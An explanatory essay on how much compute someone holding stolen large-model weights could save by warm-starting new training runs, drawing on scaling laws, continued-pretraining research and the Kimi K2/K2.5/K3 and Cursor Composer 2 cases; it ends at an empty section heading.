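# Warm-starting new training runs from existing large model weights

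## What a warm start is and what a thief would hold

A warm start means training a neural network from the weights of an already trained model, rather than from random numbers, as in training from scratch. Companies warm-start their own models to save compute (the computing work of training), and some build on models that other companies have released. Someone who steals a model could try the same thing. The thief could run the stolen model as it is, but it is less clear whether they could also use it to train a stronger one, and how much compute starting from it would save.

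The US research organisation RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly (*Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024).

### Weights and compute

A language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the matrices. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage. Training sets them in two phases. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then uses example answers, ratings and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant or an agent. The scaling laws below, and most experiments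 on warm starts, concern pretraining.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions and multiplications. For a language model the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, explains the factor of six. Running the model forwards on one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about twice as many, which adds four. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an online textbook chapter, derives the same rule by adding up the matrix multiplications. It ignores the dot products in attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, which is reasonable when the model trains on short stretches of text. By this rule, training a model with 70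 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule needs one adjustment for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. A dense model uses all its weights on every token. An MoE holds several parallel versions (experts) of each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) studies layers in which attention has 4 units of parameters and the feed-forward block has 12, so a dense layer has 16. With eight experts, two of them active per token, the layer stores 4 + 8 × 12 = 100 units but uses only 4 + 2 × 12 = 28 on each token. The compute formula counts only the 28 active units, so the size of a stolen MoE on disk is a poor guide to how much compute its owner used to train it.

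### The scaling law and tokens per parameter

Pretraining aims to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results to one formula, often known by the name of their own model, Chinchilla:

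L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. A, B and the exponents α and β come from the fit.

The original constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They traced the poor original fit to rounding and to an optimizer that had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

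L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974. At that loss, the model assigns the correct next token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average. The constants hold for one recipe, meaning one combination of architecture, data, optimizer and settings. A better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute.

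Tokens per parameter is D divided by N, here 20. For a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.978 for a model twice Chinchilla's size trained on half the tokens, and 1.979 for one half its size trained on twice the tokens. The best ratio in the corrected fit is around 20, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that it stays there under three ways of counting the original models' parameters, even though the counts differ by as much as 15.2%.

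Developers have good reason to go well past 20, though, because the penalty for missing the optimum is small and a model of half the size costs about half as much to run. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, note that even tiny models are now trained on trillions of tokens. This is a problem for anyone planning a warm start, because their experiments suggest that a heavily trained model has less plasticity, or remaining ability to learn from new data.

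### Four kinds of warm start

- Continued pretraining keeps the model's shape and trains it further on a large amount of new text.
- Model growth builds the starting weights of a larger model from a smaller one by widening its layers or adding more of them, often so that the outputs are unchanged at the moment of growth (function preservation); the growth factor g is the new parameter count divided by the old.
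- Upcycling turns a dense model into an MoE by copying each trained feed-forward block into all the experts and adding a router with random weights.
- Replacing components swaps one part of the design, such as the attention mechanism, and trains until the rest of the network has adjusted to it.

### What the files would contain

RAND lists only two things a thief needs to run stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one respondent pointed out that a weight file at least lists its tensors (the arrays of numbers) and their sizes, and probably gives each a useful name. A thief could try each of the standard activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between matrices) and keep whichever scores best.

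Another respondent, less optimistic, guessed that reconstructing the architecture from named tensors alone could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the design contained. He noted that outsiders needed a fair amount of work to get Google's Gemma running properly, even with a paper and a faulty implementation. Still, he and others in the thread expected that a thief who could take the weights could also take much of the code. That seems right, and it makes the architecture a smaller obstacle than it first appears.

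The more serious gaps concern training. A thief who copies files from the servers that answer users' requests would probably get the post-trained model, possibly with its numbers rounded to save memory. The base checkpoint may be stored elsewhere. More next-token training would overwrite some of the effects of post-training, so the thief would have to redo post-training afterward.

Those servers also don't need the optimizer's internal state. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, which record the recent size and direction of its updates. Liew and colleagues reused these averages when they extended their own runs, but a thief would have to start them from zero.

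The learning-rate schedule is missing too. The learning rate sets the size of the optimizer's steps, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Liew and Kato cut theirs to a tenth of its peak. Raising it again on finished weights can do harm, so they also tested warm starts from checkpoints saved before the rate was lowered. An owner can keep such checkpoints, but a thief has only the copy they could reach.

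A thief could partly replace the training data, since companies often scrape it from public sources or buy it from aggregators. But trainers commonly mix some of the old data into a continued run to keep the model from losing earlier capabilities (Liew and Kato used a quarter in one set of runs), and a thief could only approximate that mix.

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) studies the closest academic match to the thief's position. Its growth method needs the starting model's weights but not its optimizer state or schedule, and the paper treats the compute used to train that model as unknown. However, it assumes that the dataset the starting model was trained on is known, and a thief couldn't count on knowing that.

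Finally, a thief would lack the company's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a company's techniques as scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and adds that access to the weights can reveal some of them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks weights give away the architecture and not much else, unless the company trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could extract the secrets by questioning the model.

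### Two ways of counting the savings

The natural way to measure a warm start is to compare the compute it needs to reach a given loss with the compute a run from scratch would need. The main choice is whether to count the compute already spent on the starting model.

Suppose a thief steals the 70-billion-parameter model above, which its owner trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, reaching a loss of 1.974. If the thief trains it on another 1.4 trillion tokens, and we generously assume that the weights respond as if the original run had never stopped, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.957. A run from scratch would need all 2.8 trillion tokens, or 11.8 × 10^23 FLOP, to reach that loss. The thief uses 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, half as much. A researcher who also counts the compute used to train the starting model would get 11.8 × 10^23 FLOP for both approaches and report no saving.

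Without the generous assumption, the old weights might respond slowly to further training, and the second run might level off at a loss of 1.965 however long it lasts. The run from scratch would still reach 1.957. A thief who wants that lower loss would then need the full 11.8 × 10^23 of compute, and the stolen weights would save none of it, however much it took to train them.

Something like this happens in practice, at least at small scale. Liew and Kato stacked a second copy of the layers onto a half-billion-parameter model, trained the resulting one-billion-parameter model, and compared it with a model of that size trained from scratch. The grown model was ahead after few additional tokens, but its progress slowed with more tokens and the model trained from scratch overtook it. Across more than 450 runs, the longer the starting model had trained, the more slowly the loss fell in the second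 stage. Their largest model had only a billion parameters, so it is unknown where the curves would cross for a frontier model.

Published figures differ on whether they count the compute used to train the starting model. Epoch AI's database includes the compute of any pretrained base model in a model's total, which is sensible for a record of what a model took to make but overstates the compute a thief would need. For a model of 287 million parameters, Mallik and colleagues calculated the largest growth factor at which a warm start still beat training from scratch. At their largest compute budget, it was about 4.6 when they left out the starting model's compute, which is the relevant case for a thief. When they included that compute, the factor fell to 1, meaning that no growth was worth doing.

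*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2022) compared upcycled models with further training of the same dense model. Both start from the same checkpoint, so the comparison leaves out the compute already spent on it, as a thief would want. But it compares two uses of the checkpoint, so a win for upcycling does not show that starting from the checkpoint is better than starting fresh.

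### An expensive run and an ageing design

The concern about stolen weights is based on what it took to produce them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and points out that anyone who wants to reproduce such weights without stealing them needs the compute, the data and the algorithmic improvements. A thief gets the combined result of all three by stealing the weights.

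However, the weights are tied to the design their owner chose when the run began, and designs become outdated quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. In the worked example, the warm start saved the thief half the compute. At the reported rate, a run from scratch with a recipe eight months newer would save the same amount, and one with a recipe sixteen months newer would need half as much compute as the warm start.

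I would not lean too hard on that arithmetic.

This reading is the harshest because it ties the warm run to the old recipe throughout. A warm start can use better data and a better optimizer from its first step, and only changes to the architecture are limited by the shape of the stolen weights. The thief also needs the newer recipe, which the weights do not contain.

The savings also depend on how much training the successor gets. Under the generous assumption, stolen weights are worth only the tokens they were trained on, so a thief who wants a model of the same size with ten times the training saves at most a tenth of the compute.

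Stolen weights are worth most to a thief whose training methods are less efficient than the owner's. A model's effective compute is the compute that a fixed reference recipe would need to match its performance from scratch. If the thief's recipe is half as efficient as the owner's, the thief would need about 11.8 × 10^23 FLOP to match the stolen model, which the owner trained with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

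## Continued pretraining by a model's owner: Kimi K2 to K2.5

Continued pretraining is the simplest kind of warm start. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, used it on a trillion-parameter model and described much of the process. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) covers the starting model, and *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) covers its successor.

### The starting model

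K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32.6 billion of which are active for each token. Each expert layer has 384 experts, and each token passes through eight of them. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and knowledge-rich documents. At six operations per active parameter per token, that run took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly five times the compute used for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example.

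Moonshot trained K2 with Muon, a newer alternative to the AdamW optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. In the company's earlier experiments, Muon substantially outperformed AdamW on the same compute and data. But attention scores can grow uncontrollably during a long run with Muon, so Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the relevant weights whenever a score passes 100. K2 finished training without a loss spike.

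Training with Muon makes it less of a problem for a thief to lack the optimizer's running averages. Muon keeps one per weight, while AdamW keeps two. Muon builds its average from recent gradients (the direction and size of the weight change computed from each batch of text), and at a typical setting a gradient's influence halves about every 14 steps. K2's run lasted roughly 200,000 steps, so a thief who restarted the average from zero would rebuild it almost at once. Lacking the training schedule and data would be a bigger problem.

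### Another 15 trillion tokens

Moonshot started the main stage of K2.5 from a "near-end" K2 checkpoint, saved shortly before the original run finished. It probably chose this checkpoint because the learning rate had not yet reached its lowest point. Moonshot publicly released K2's base and post-trained checkpoints, so an outsider trying to repeat this would probably have had to start from the finished base.

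K2.5 also reads images and video, so Moonshot first trained a vision encoder, a small network that turns pictures into inputs for the language model. Moonshot warm-started the encoder from an existing image model called SigLIP. The encoder processed about a trillion tokens while attached to a 16-billion-parameter language model instead of the full K2, which reduced the compute needed. Moonshot then briefly trained only the small connector between the encoder and K2.

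Moonshot next trained the language model and the encoder together on 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. This joint stage used almost all the compute. Finally, Moonshot trained on 500 billion tokens and then 200 billion, as the sequence length grew from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens.

By the same rule as before, the joint and long-context stages took about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a slight underestimate because the rule omits attention's dot products, which matter more on long sequences. Moonshot used about as much compute on the continuation as it had on K2. A thief who had taken K2 and wanted to make K2.5 would still have needed all the compute for the continuation, so the stolen weights would have saved at most half of the total.

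Moonshot mostly kept K2's data distribution, but added text the model had not seen, gave more weight to code, and capped the number of passes over any one source. Some evidence from K2's development supports the cap. Moonshot continued training an early checkpoint on encyclopedia text in several ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the raw text, 27.4% after ten passes over a version rephrased by another language model, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rephrasings.

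A thief can use the same technique, and could even have the stolen model do the rephrasing. But the thief cannot easily find out which documents the model has already seen and how often. Moonshot could choose 15 trillion tokens knowing what was in the previous 15 trillion. A thief who scraped the web would collect much of the same material, and training on it again would take as much compute as training on new text.

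Moonshot also tested when to introduce images. It trained several models on the same total of text and image tokens, varying when images first appeared. The model scored 43.8 on visual reasoning when images made up 10% of the mix from the start, 40.7 when they made up 20% from the halfway point, and 39.0 when they made up half of the mix after 80% of the run. Text scores differed less. Knowledge scores, for example, were 45.5, 43.9 and 43.1. Moonshot concluded that early is better and mixed images in at a constant rate throughout the joint stage. Counting K2's text-only run, though, K2.5 was first trained on images about halfway through its pretraining, as in the second of these tests. If these small runs are a guide, starting from a text-only model lowered K2.5's vision scores by a few points and had very little effect on its text scores.

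### What K2.5 gained

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is with K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that Moonshot had post-trained to reason at length before answering. The numbers in brackets are average answer lengths in thousands of tokens.

| Benchmark | K2 Thinking | K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.5 (30) | 96.1 (25) |
| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.4 (35) | 95.4 (27) |
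| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.6 (37) | 81.8 (36) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.6 (25) | 85.0 (18) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.5 (13) | 87.6 (14) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 23.9 (29) | 31.5 (24) |

K2.5 does better on every row, usually with shorter answers. It also accepts visual input, which K2 did not. But much besides pretraining changed between the two models. Moonshot also trained K2.5 on new example answers and ran a new round of reinforcement learning that included visual problems. Reinforcement learning on the visual problems alone raised the GPQA score from 84.3 to 86.4, a gain equal to two-thirds of K2.5's lead over K2 Thinking on that test. The extra pretraining probably did little to shorten answers. Moonshot developed a reward scheme that alternates between limiting and not limiting answer length, and applying it to K2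 Thinking shortened answers by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Moonshot's main results also don't include a model of K2's shape trained from random weights on all 30 trillion tokens. Such a run would have taken about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a company has little reason to do it when it already owns the checkpoint. K2.5 therefore shows that a trillion-parameter model can improve from a second run as long as its first, but not whether the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the old weights helped K2.5 as much as the same compute would have in a run from scratch. Moonshot also released K2.5's post-trained weights, and the coding-tool company Cursor later built on them.

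### Raising the learning rate without losing the old skills

A finished run ends at a tiny learning rate. Continuing at that rate is safe, but the model learns little from each new token. Researchers therefore usually "re-warm" the model by raising the learning rate over a short stretch of steps, then letting it fall again as in an ordinary run.

Gupta, Thérien, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They pretrained a 410-million-parameter model on the Pile, a public text collection, then continued on about 300 billion tokens of another, SlimPajama. Re-warming the learning rate raised the loss on both collections at first. With more training, the loss on SlimPajama fell below that of a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama alone. A higher peak learning rate helped the model learn the new text but made it forget more of the old.

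Forgetting happens because each update improves predictions only on the current batch. Nothing preserves the model's performance on text that no longer appears, and large steps move the weights further from where that performance was good. The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing in some of the old data.

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien, Gupta and colleagues (2024) combined re-warming the learning rate, decaying it again on a fresh schedule, and replaying a small share of old data, around 5%. The continued models matched models trained from scratch on the old and new data combined, both on final loss and on average benchmark scores. This held at about 400 million parameters for changes from one English collection to another and from English to German, and at 10 billion parameters for the English-to-English change.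 Continued training needed roughly half the compute because it processed only the new collection and a little of the old one, while training from scratch processed both in full.

That is the clearest published support for the earlier worked example's generous assumption that old weights respond as if their run had never stopped. However, Ibrahim's team could replay the old dataset and used the same architecture and broadly the same recipe in both arms, whereas a thief would be choosing between old weights and a newer recipe. The team's 10-billion-parameter model is also about a hundredth of K2's size.

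K2.5's data mix extended K2's distribution instead of replacing it. This was in effect very heavy replay, so forgetting should have been mild. Someone who stole the weights would need a substitute for the old corpus, and it would most likely lack text that Moonshot wrote or generated for itself.

*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh, Patwary and colleagues, 2024), from Nvidia, describes a way to continue pretraining without raising the learning rate again. The continued run starts at the low rate where pretraining ended, and the rate falls from there. The data also changes in two steps, first towards knowledge-rich sources and then, late in the run, towards question-and-answer text. On a well-trained 15-billion-parameter model, this improved average accuracy by 9% over continuing with the original data. The comparison is between two ways of using the same checkpoint, so it doesn't cover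 training from scratch. The result suggests that a modest amount of further training on well-chosen data doesn't need a return to a high learning rate.

The choice of training data can matter more than the amount. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) continued pretraining Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Portuguese text. One version trained on 100 billion tokens. Another trained only on the educational and scientific part of the same corpus, 10 billion tokens, and scored higher with a fifth of the compute. The team had no access to Meta's training data, which put them in much the same position as someone who had stolen the weights. Llama 2 had been trained on little Portuguese, and gains come more easily in such a language than in areas where a stolen model is already strong.

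### Against a fresh start

The most careful recent comparison with training from scratch is in Icelandic. In *Beyond IceBERT*, Einarsson (2026) trained encoders, which are models that fill in hidden words in a passage and are used more for classifying and tagging text than for writing it. He used six sizes, from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, each with exactly the same shape as an English encoder released by other researchers. This let him train each size twice, once from the English weights and once from scratch, with the same Icelandic text, schedule and vocabulary.

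Every model trained for 10, 20, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter. At every size, the warm starts needed 40 tokens per parameter or fewer to reach the loss of a scratch run at 80. To test whether this carried over to practical use, Einarsson fine-tuned the models on tasks including answering questions, recognising names, judging whether sentences are acceptable and spotting sentences with errors. On these four tasks, a warm start at 80 tokens per parameter matched or beat a scratch run at 160, except at 25 million parameters, where it was 2 points behind on error detection. Apart from that case, the warm start halved the Icelandic text needed, and it also halved the compute because the models in each pair had the same shape.

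The warm start saved more tokens in some cases. At 136 million parameters, training the English model further on 20 tokens per parameter worked about as well as training from scratch on 160. At 1 billion parameters, 10 tokens per parameter worked about as well as 80 from scratch. In 170 comparisons at equal budgets, the warm start was significantly better in 104 and significantly worse in none.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) proposed a useful way of expressing such savings, which Einarsson recounts. They define the effective data transferred as the extra data a scratch model would need to reach the same loss:

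effective data transferred = D(scratch) − D(warm)

where both terms are the tokens needed to reach a given loss. Applying the same idea to the task scores of the billion-parameter model, 10 billion tokens after a warm start did the work of 80 billion from scratch. The English weights were worth about 70 billion tokens of Icelandic.

Einarsson's position is closer to a thief's than Moonshot's is, because he started from weights that someone else had trained, didn't rely on the original schedule, and used his own data and vocabulary. He set the embedding of each new Icelandic token (the list of numbers that represents it) to the average of the embeddings of the English tokens it breaks into. When he discarded the old embeddings and kept only the layers, he still recovered 62% to 90% of the improvement in loss. A thief could therefore replace a stolen model's vocabulary and keep most of the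 benefit.

The warm-started model even kept skills from data that Einarsson never used. On an Icelandic translation of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which noun a pronoun refers to, the billion-parameter model trained from scratch scored 59.2% and the warm-started one 78.7%. The English source model had trained on WinoGrande questions with their answers, and that knowledge probably survived translation and explains part of the difference. This makes the benchmark unreliable, and Einarsson left the affected models out of its ranking. A thief who warm-started from a company's weights would also gain some of what the model had learned from the company's expensive training data.

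Several features of the study favor the warm start, which limits what it shows about frontier models. Einarsson had only 9 billion tokens of Icelandic, so the billion-parameter model went through the same text about nine times to reach 80 tokens per parameter. A model trained from scratch on so little text has more to gain from outside knowledge. The largest scratch run also used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual estimate, some 6,000 times less than K2's. At each of the two largest sizes, Einarsson did only one run per arm. When Einarsson repeated one scratch run with an identical recipe, its score for judging sentences changed by 3.1 points, so small differences on that task may be noise.

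Earlier studies of language transfer found savings in a similar or wider range. In Einarsson's review, continuing training from English to Chinese saved 25% to 50% of the tokens, another method matched models trained from scratch with 20% to 50% of their tokens, and a third needed up to 64 times less training. Einarsson also cites work that estimates the amounts of training at which a run from scratch overtakes one started from a multilingual checkpoint, so the advantage does not always last.

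### When old weights stop learning well

In the Icelandic runs, the gap in loss shrank from between 0.29 and 0.88 at 10 tokens per parameter to between 0.08 and 0.14 at 80. A shrinking gap is normal even when the old tokens still count in full, because they become a smaller part of the total. If the 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example, with its head start of 1.4 trillion tokens, responds perfectly to further training, the corrected scaling formula puts its loss 0.017 below that of a scratch run after both have trained on 1.4 trillion new tokens. After 14 trillion new tokens each, the lead is only about 0.001.

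The sign of lost plasticity is that a model trained from scratch outperforms the warm-started one at the same training budget. Ash and Adams (2020) documented this in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained some image classifiers on half of a dataset until the classifiers had learned it thoroughly, then continued on the full dataset, as a company might when new data arrives. They trained others on the full dataset from random weights. Both groups ended with similar training loss, but the warm-started classifiers did worse on images they had not seen. Shrinking the old weights and adding a little random noise before continuing, a method Ash and Adams call shrink-and-perturb, recovered much of the difference.

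A thief who continues training a large language model should face a smaller warm-start penalty than the image classifiers did. The classifiers passed over a small set of images many times and had more or less memorised it before the new ones came in, whereas a large language model sees most of its text once or a few times and ends pretraining with plenty left to learn. Ibrahim's 10-billion-parameter result fits this, since the continued model showed no penalty compared with training from scratch. Liew and Kato's heavily trained models did fall behind, but the researchers had also doubled the number of layers, so it is hard to separate the effect of old weights from the effect of growth.

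The size of the weights could be part of the mechanism. Muon's step size depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the size of the gradient. If weights grow during a long run, the same step changes them by a smaller proportion, so the model changes more slowly. Weight decay, which optimizers usually include and Moonshot used in K2, limits this growth by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A thief can check for this cause more easily than for most others, by measuring the size of the stolen weights directly.

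Long pretraining can also make a model harder to post-train. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints from the same run of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. One had seen 2.3 trillion tokens and the other 3 trillion. After identical instruction training, the longer-trained one scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers traced this to the model becoming more sensitive as pretraining goes on, so that any change to its weights does more damage to what it has learned. This matters to a thief who continues pretraining, because the model becomes more overtrained and the thief must then post-train it again.

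Those checkpoints had seen 2,300 and 3,000 tokens per parameter, far more than K2. K2 had seen about 15 tokens per parameter counting all its parameters, or about 475 counting only the active ones, and the second run doubled both figures. Experiments on dense models can't settle which count predicts plasticity in a mixture of experts. After post-training, K2.5 beat K2 Thinking across the board, so any loss of plasticity was not severe. A model with fewer total parameters and a longer training run would be riskier to steal as a starting point for further training, even if it performed just as well when stolen.

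### Kimi K3 and the question of starting again

Moonshot continued pretraining K2 once and then changed the design. In July 2026, a year after the K2 report, it announced K3 on its Kimi site. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active per token according to the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Most of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a compact running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every earlier one. Attention Residuals let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving them all added together.

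Moonshot does not state in the launch post or the abstract whether it used any of K2's weights in K3. The newsletter arxiviq doesn't mention it either in *Kimi K3*, a long summary of the technical report. The shapes of the two models offer some evidence. K3's figures here come from its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*.

| | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Main width | 7,168 | 7,168 |
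| Width of each expert's input | 7,168 | 3,584 |
| Inner width of each expert | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Experts per layer | 384 | 896 |
| Experts active per token | 8 | 16 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 96 |

K2 and K3 have the same main width, but nearly all their weights are in the experts, whose dimensions differ. Each expert consists of three matrices that connect its input width to its inner width. K2 has about 44 million weights per expert. Across 384 experts in each of 60 expert layers, that makes 1.01 trillion weights, or 98% of the model. K3 has 33 million per expert and 2.72 trillion in all its experts, also 98%. K2's experts are too wide on one side and too narrow on the other to fit K3, so Moonshot would have had to compress and stretch every one of them. The embedding table could carry over more easily, but at K3's vocabulary of 160,000 tokens it has only about 1.1 billion weights, well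 under a thousandth of the model.

A direct warm start from K2 therefore looks unlikely, although Moonshot could have converted the weights by some less obvious route. The training schedule is consistent with either starting point. Rots (2026), who independently implemented K3 from the published paper, describes a brief learning-rate warm-up, a gradual decay, and training sequences that grow from 8,000 tokens to a million. A run from random weights would follow a schedule like this, but so could a continuation that warmed the learning rate up again, and K2.5's continuation also began on short sequences.

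K2.5's vision encoder was initialized from SigLIP. When Moonshot tried that encoder in K3, according to arxiviq, the gradients spiked severely. An encoder trained from random weights along with the rest of the model trained stably and matched it on visual benchmarks, so Moonshot kept the new one. Dropping the warm start made sense even though the old weights were free, because training a new encoder of only 0.4 billion parameters took little compute, while a gradient spike in a run of this size could waste a great deal.

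Moonshot says K3's changes give it about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency. It credits the new attention, the connections between layers, a sparser arrangement of experts, and refined training and data recipes, but doesn't say in the launch post how much each contributed. The figure is close to the 2.8-fold yearly improvement implied by the eight-month halving time in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' report. If Moonshot's figure is right, a developer with K3's recipe could match K2 from scratch with about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10^24.

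Moonshot left out the breakdown of the 2.5, which a thief would most want to know. A continued run on K2's weights could adopt everything except the new attention and experts, which would need the kind of surgery used in later cases. If most of the 2.5 came from data and training, K2's weights would still have been a respectable starting point in July 2026. If most of it came from the architecture, a thief who kept those weights would have been stuck with a design that Moonshot had moved on from.

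## Continued pretraining on another company's weights: Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5

Moonshot continued training its own model, but Cursor, a US company that makes an AI coding tool, started from another company's. In early 2026 it turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into a coding model called Composer 2, apparently without Moonshot's training data or code. The Cursor Research Team described the process in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor's work is the closest public parallel, at anything near frontier scale, to the position of someone who has stolen a model's weights.

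Cursor's case is only partly like weight theft. Moonshot had already published K2.5's weights, and it welcomed Composer 2 in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot described an authorized commercial partnership in which Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor could also rent large clusters openly, get help from Fireworks engineers and publish its methods, while a thief would have to work more quietly. A thief could still read Cursor's report, which supplies some of the know-how that they wouldn't get from the weights alone.

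Cursor's March 19 launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. According to techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026), an outsider found the connection the same day in a response from Cursor's API. Co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The outsider identified the model from a leftover label, so the episode doesn't show whether outsiders could recognise a warm start from a model's behaviour alone.

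### Choosing the starting weights

Cursor compared three open models: K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. It used three private tests:

| Test | K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding knowledge (higher is better) | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Reproducing a file after many edits, average error in characters (lower is better) | 86 | 66 | 92 |
| Total loss on Cursor's own codebase, in millions (lower is better) | 13.81 | 11.75 | 14.11 |

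The knowledge questions came from moments when an earlier Composer model had needed to search the web or read a library's source code. K2.5 did best only on that test. DeepSeek V3.2 was better at keeping track of edits, and its loss on Cursor's code was 15% lower. Cursor chose K2.5 because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on the company's infrastructure. A thief gets whichever model they manage to copy, and if its design is a poor fit for their software, every later step takes more compute.

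Cursor deliberately ignored how well the candidates worked as coding agents because, in its experience, reinforcement learning changes those skills so much that early scores poorly predict the final model's. If that is right, a thief who plans to run their own reinforcement learning should care most about what the stolen model knows, and less about the owner's work on turning it into an agent.

### A base model or a deployed one?

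Cursor's report uses "base model" for K2.5 only to mean the model Cursor started from, and doesn't say whether that checkpoint had been post-trained. The best evidence is Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which says both Composers were built from the same "open-source checkpoint". Cursor therefore probably started from the K2.5 weights that Moonshot published, which were post-trained. The partnership may have given Cursor an unreleased base model, but neither company has mentioned one.

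If Cursor did use the public weights, someone holding only a deployed model could do much the same. Losing K2.5's assistant behaviour along the way didn't matter to Cursor, because it then trained in its own. Cursor's work is also mild evidence that rounded weights would be good enough for a thief. Cursor did its expert-layer arithmetic in 8-bit numbers during continued pretraining, so starting from a copy rounded to 8 bits would probably not be much of a handicap.

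### Three phases of continued pretraining

Cursor spent most of the compute for this stage on 32,000-token sequences from a mix of mainly code. It then trained for a shorter phase on 256,000-token sequences so that the model could handle long sessions in large codebases. A short third phase of supervised fine-tuning then trained the model on worked examples of targeted coding tasks.

Cursor also changed the optimizer, training Composer 2 with AdamW. Moonshot had trained K2 with MuonClip, its name for Muon combined with the rule against runaway attention scores. AdamW keeps a running average that Muon lacks, so Moonshot's optimizer state would have been incomplete for Cursor's purposes even if Moonshot had shared it, but Cursor evidently did fine without it.

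As training went on, the model's loss on Cursor's private codebase fell steadily, in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It showed no sign of levelling off early, unlike the loss of Liew and Kato's heavily trained small models. But Cursor gives neither the number of tokens nor the learning rate, and it had no run from scratch for comparison. A model that has lost some plasticity could still improve steadily, but more slowly than a fresh one.

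Cursor also added its own multi-token prediction layers, which are small extra layers that guess several tokens ahead. The full model then checks the guesses together, which is faster than producing the tokens one at a time. Cursor started these layers from random weights and trained them to match the probabilities that the main model assigned to each token. It trained them first on top of a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then jointly with the rest of the model during the last two phases. A thief could replace a missing component of this kind in the same way, since the stolen model provides the targets.

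### Does better pretraining survive reinforcement learning?

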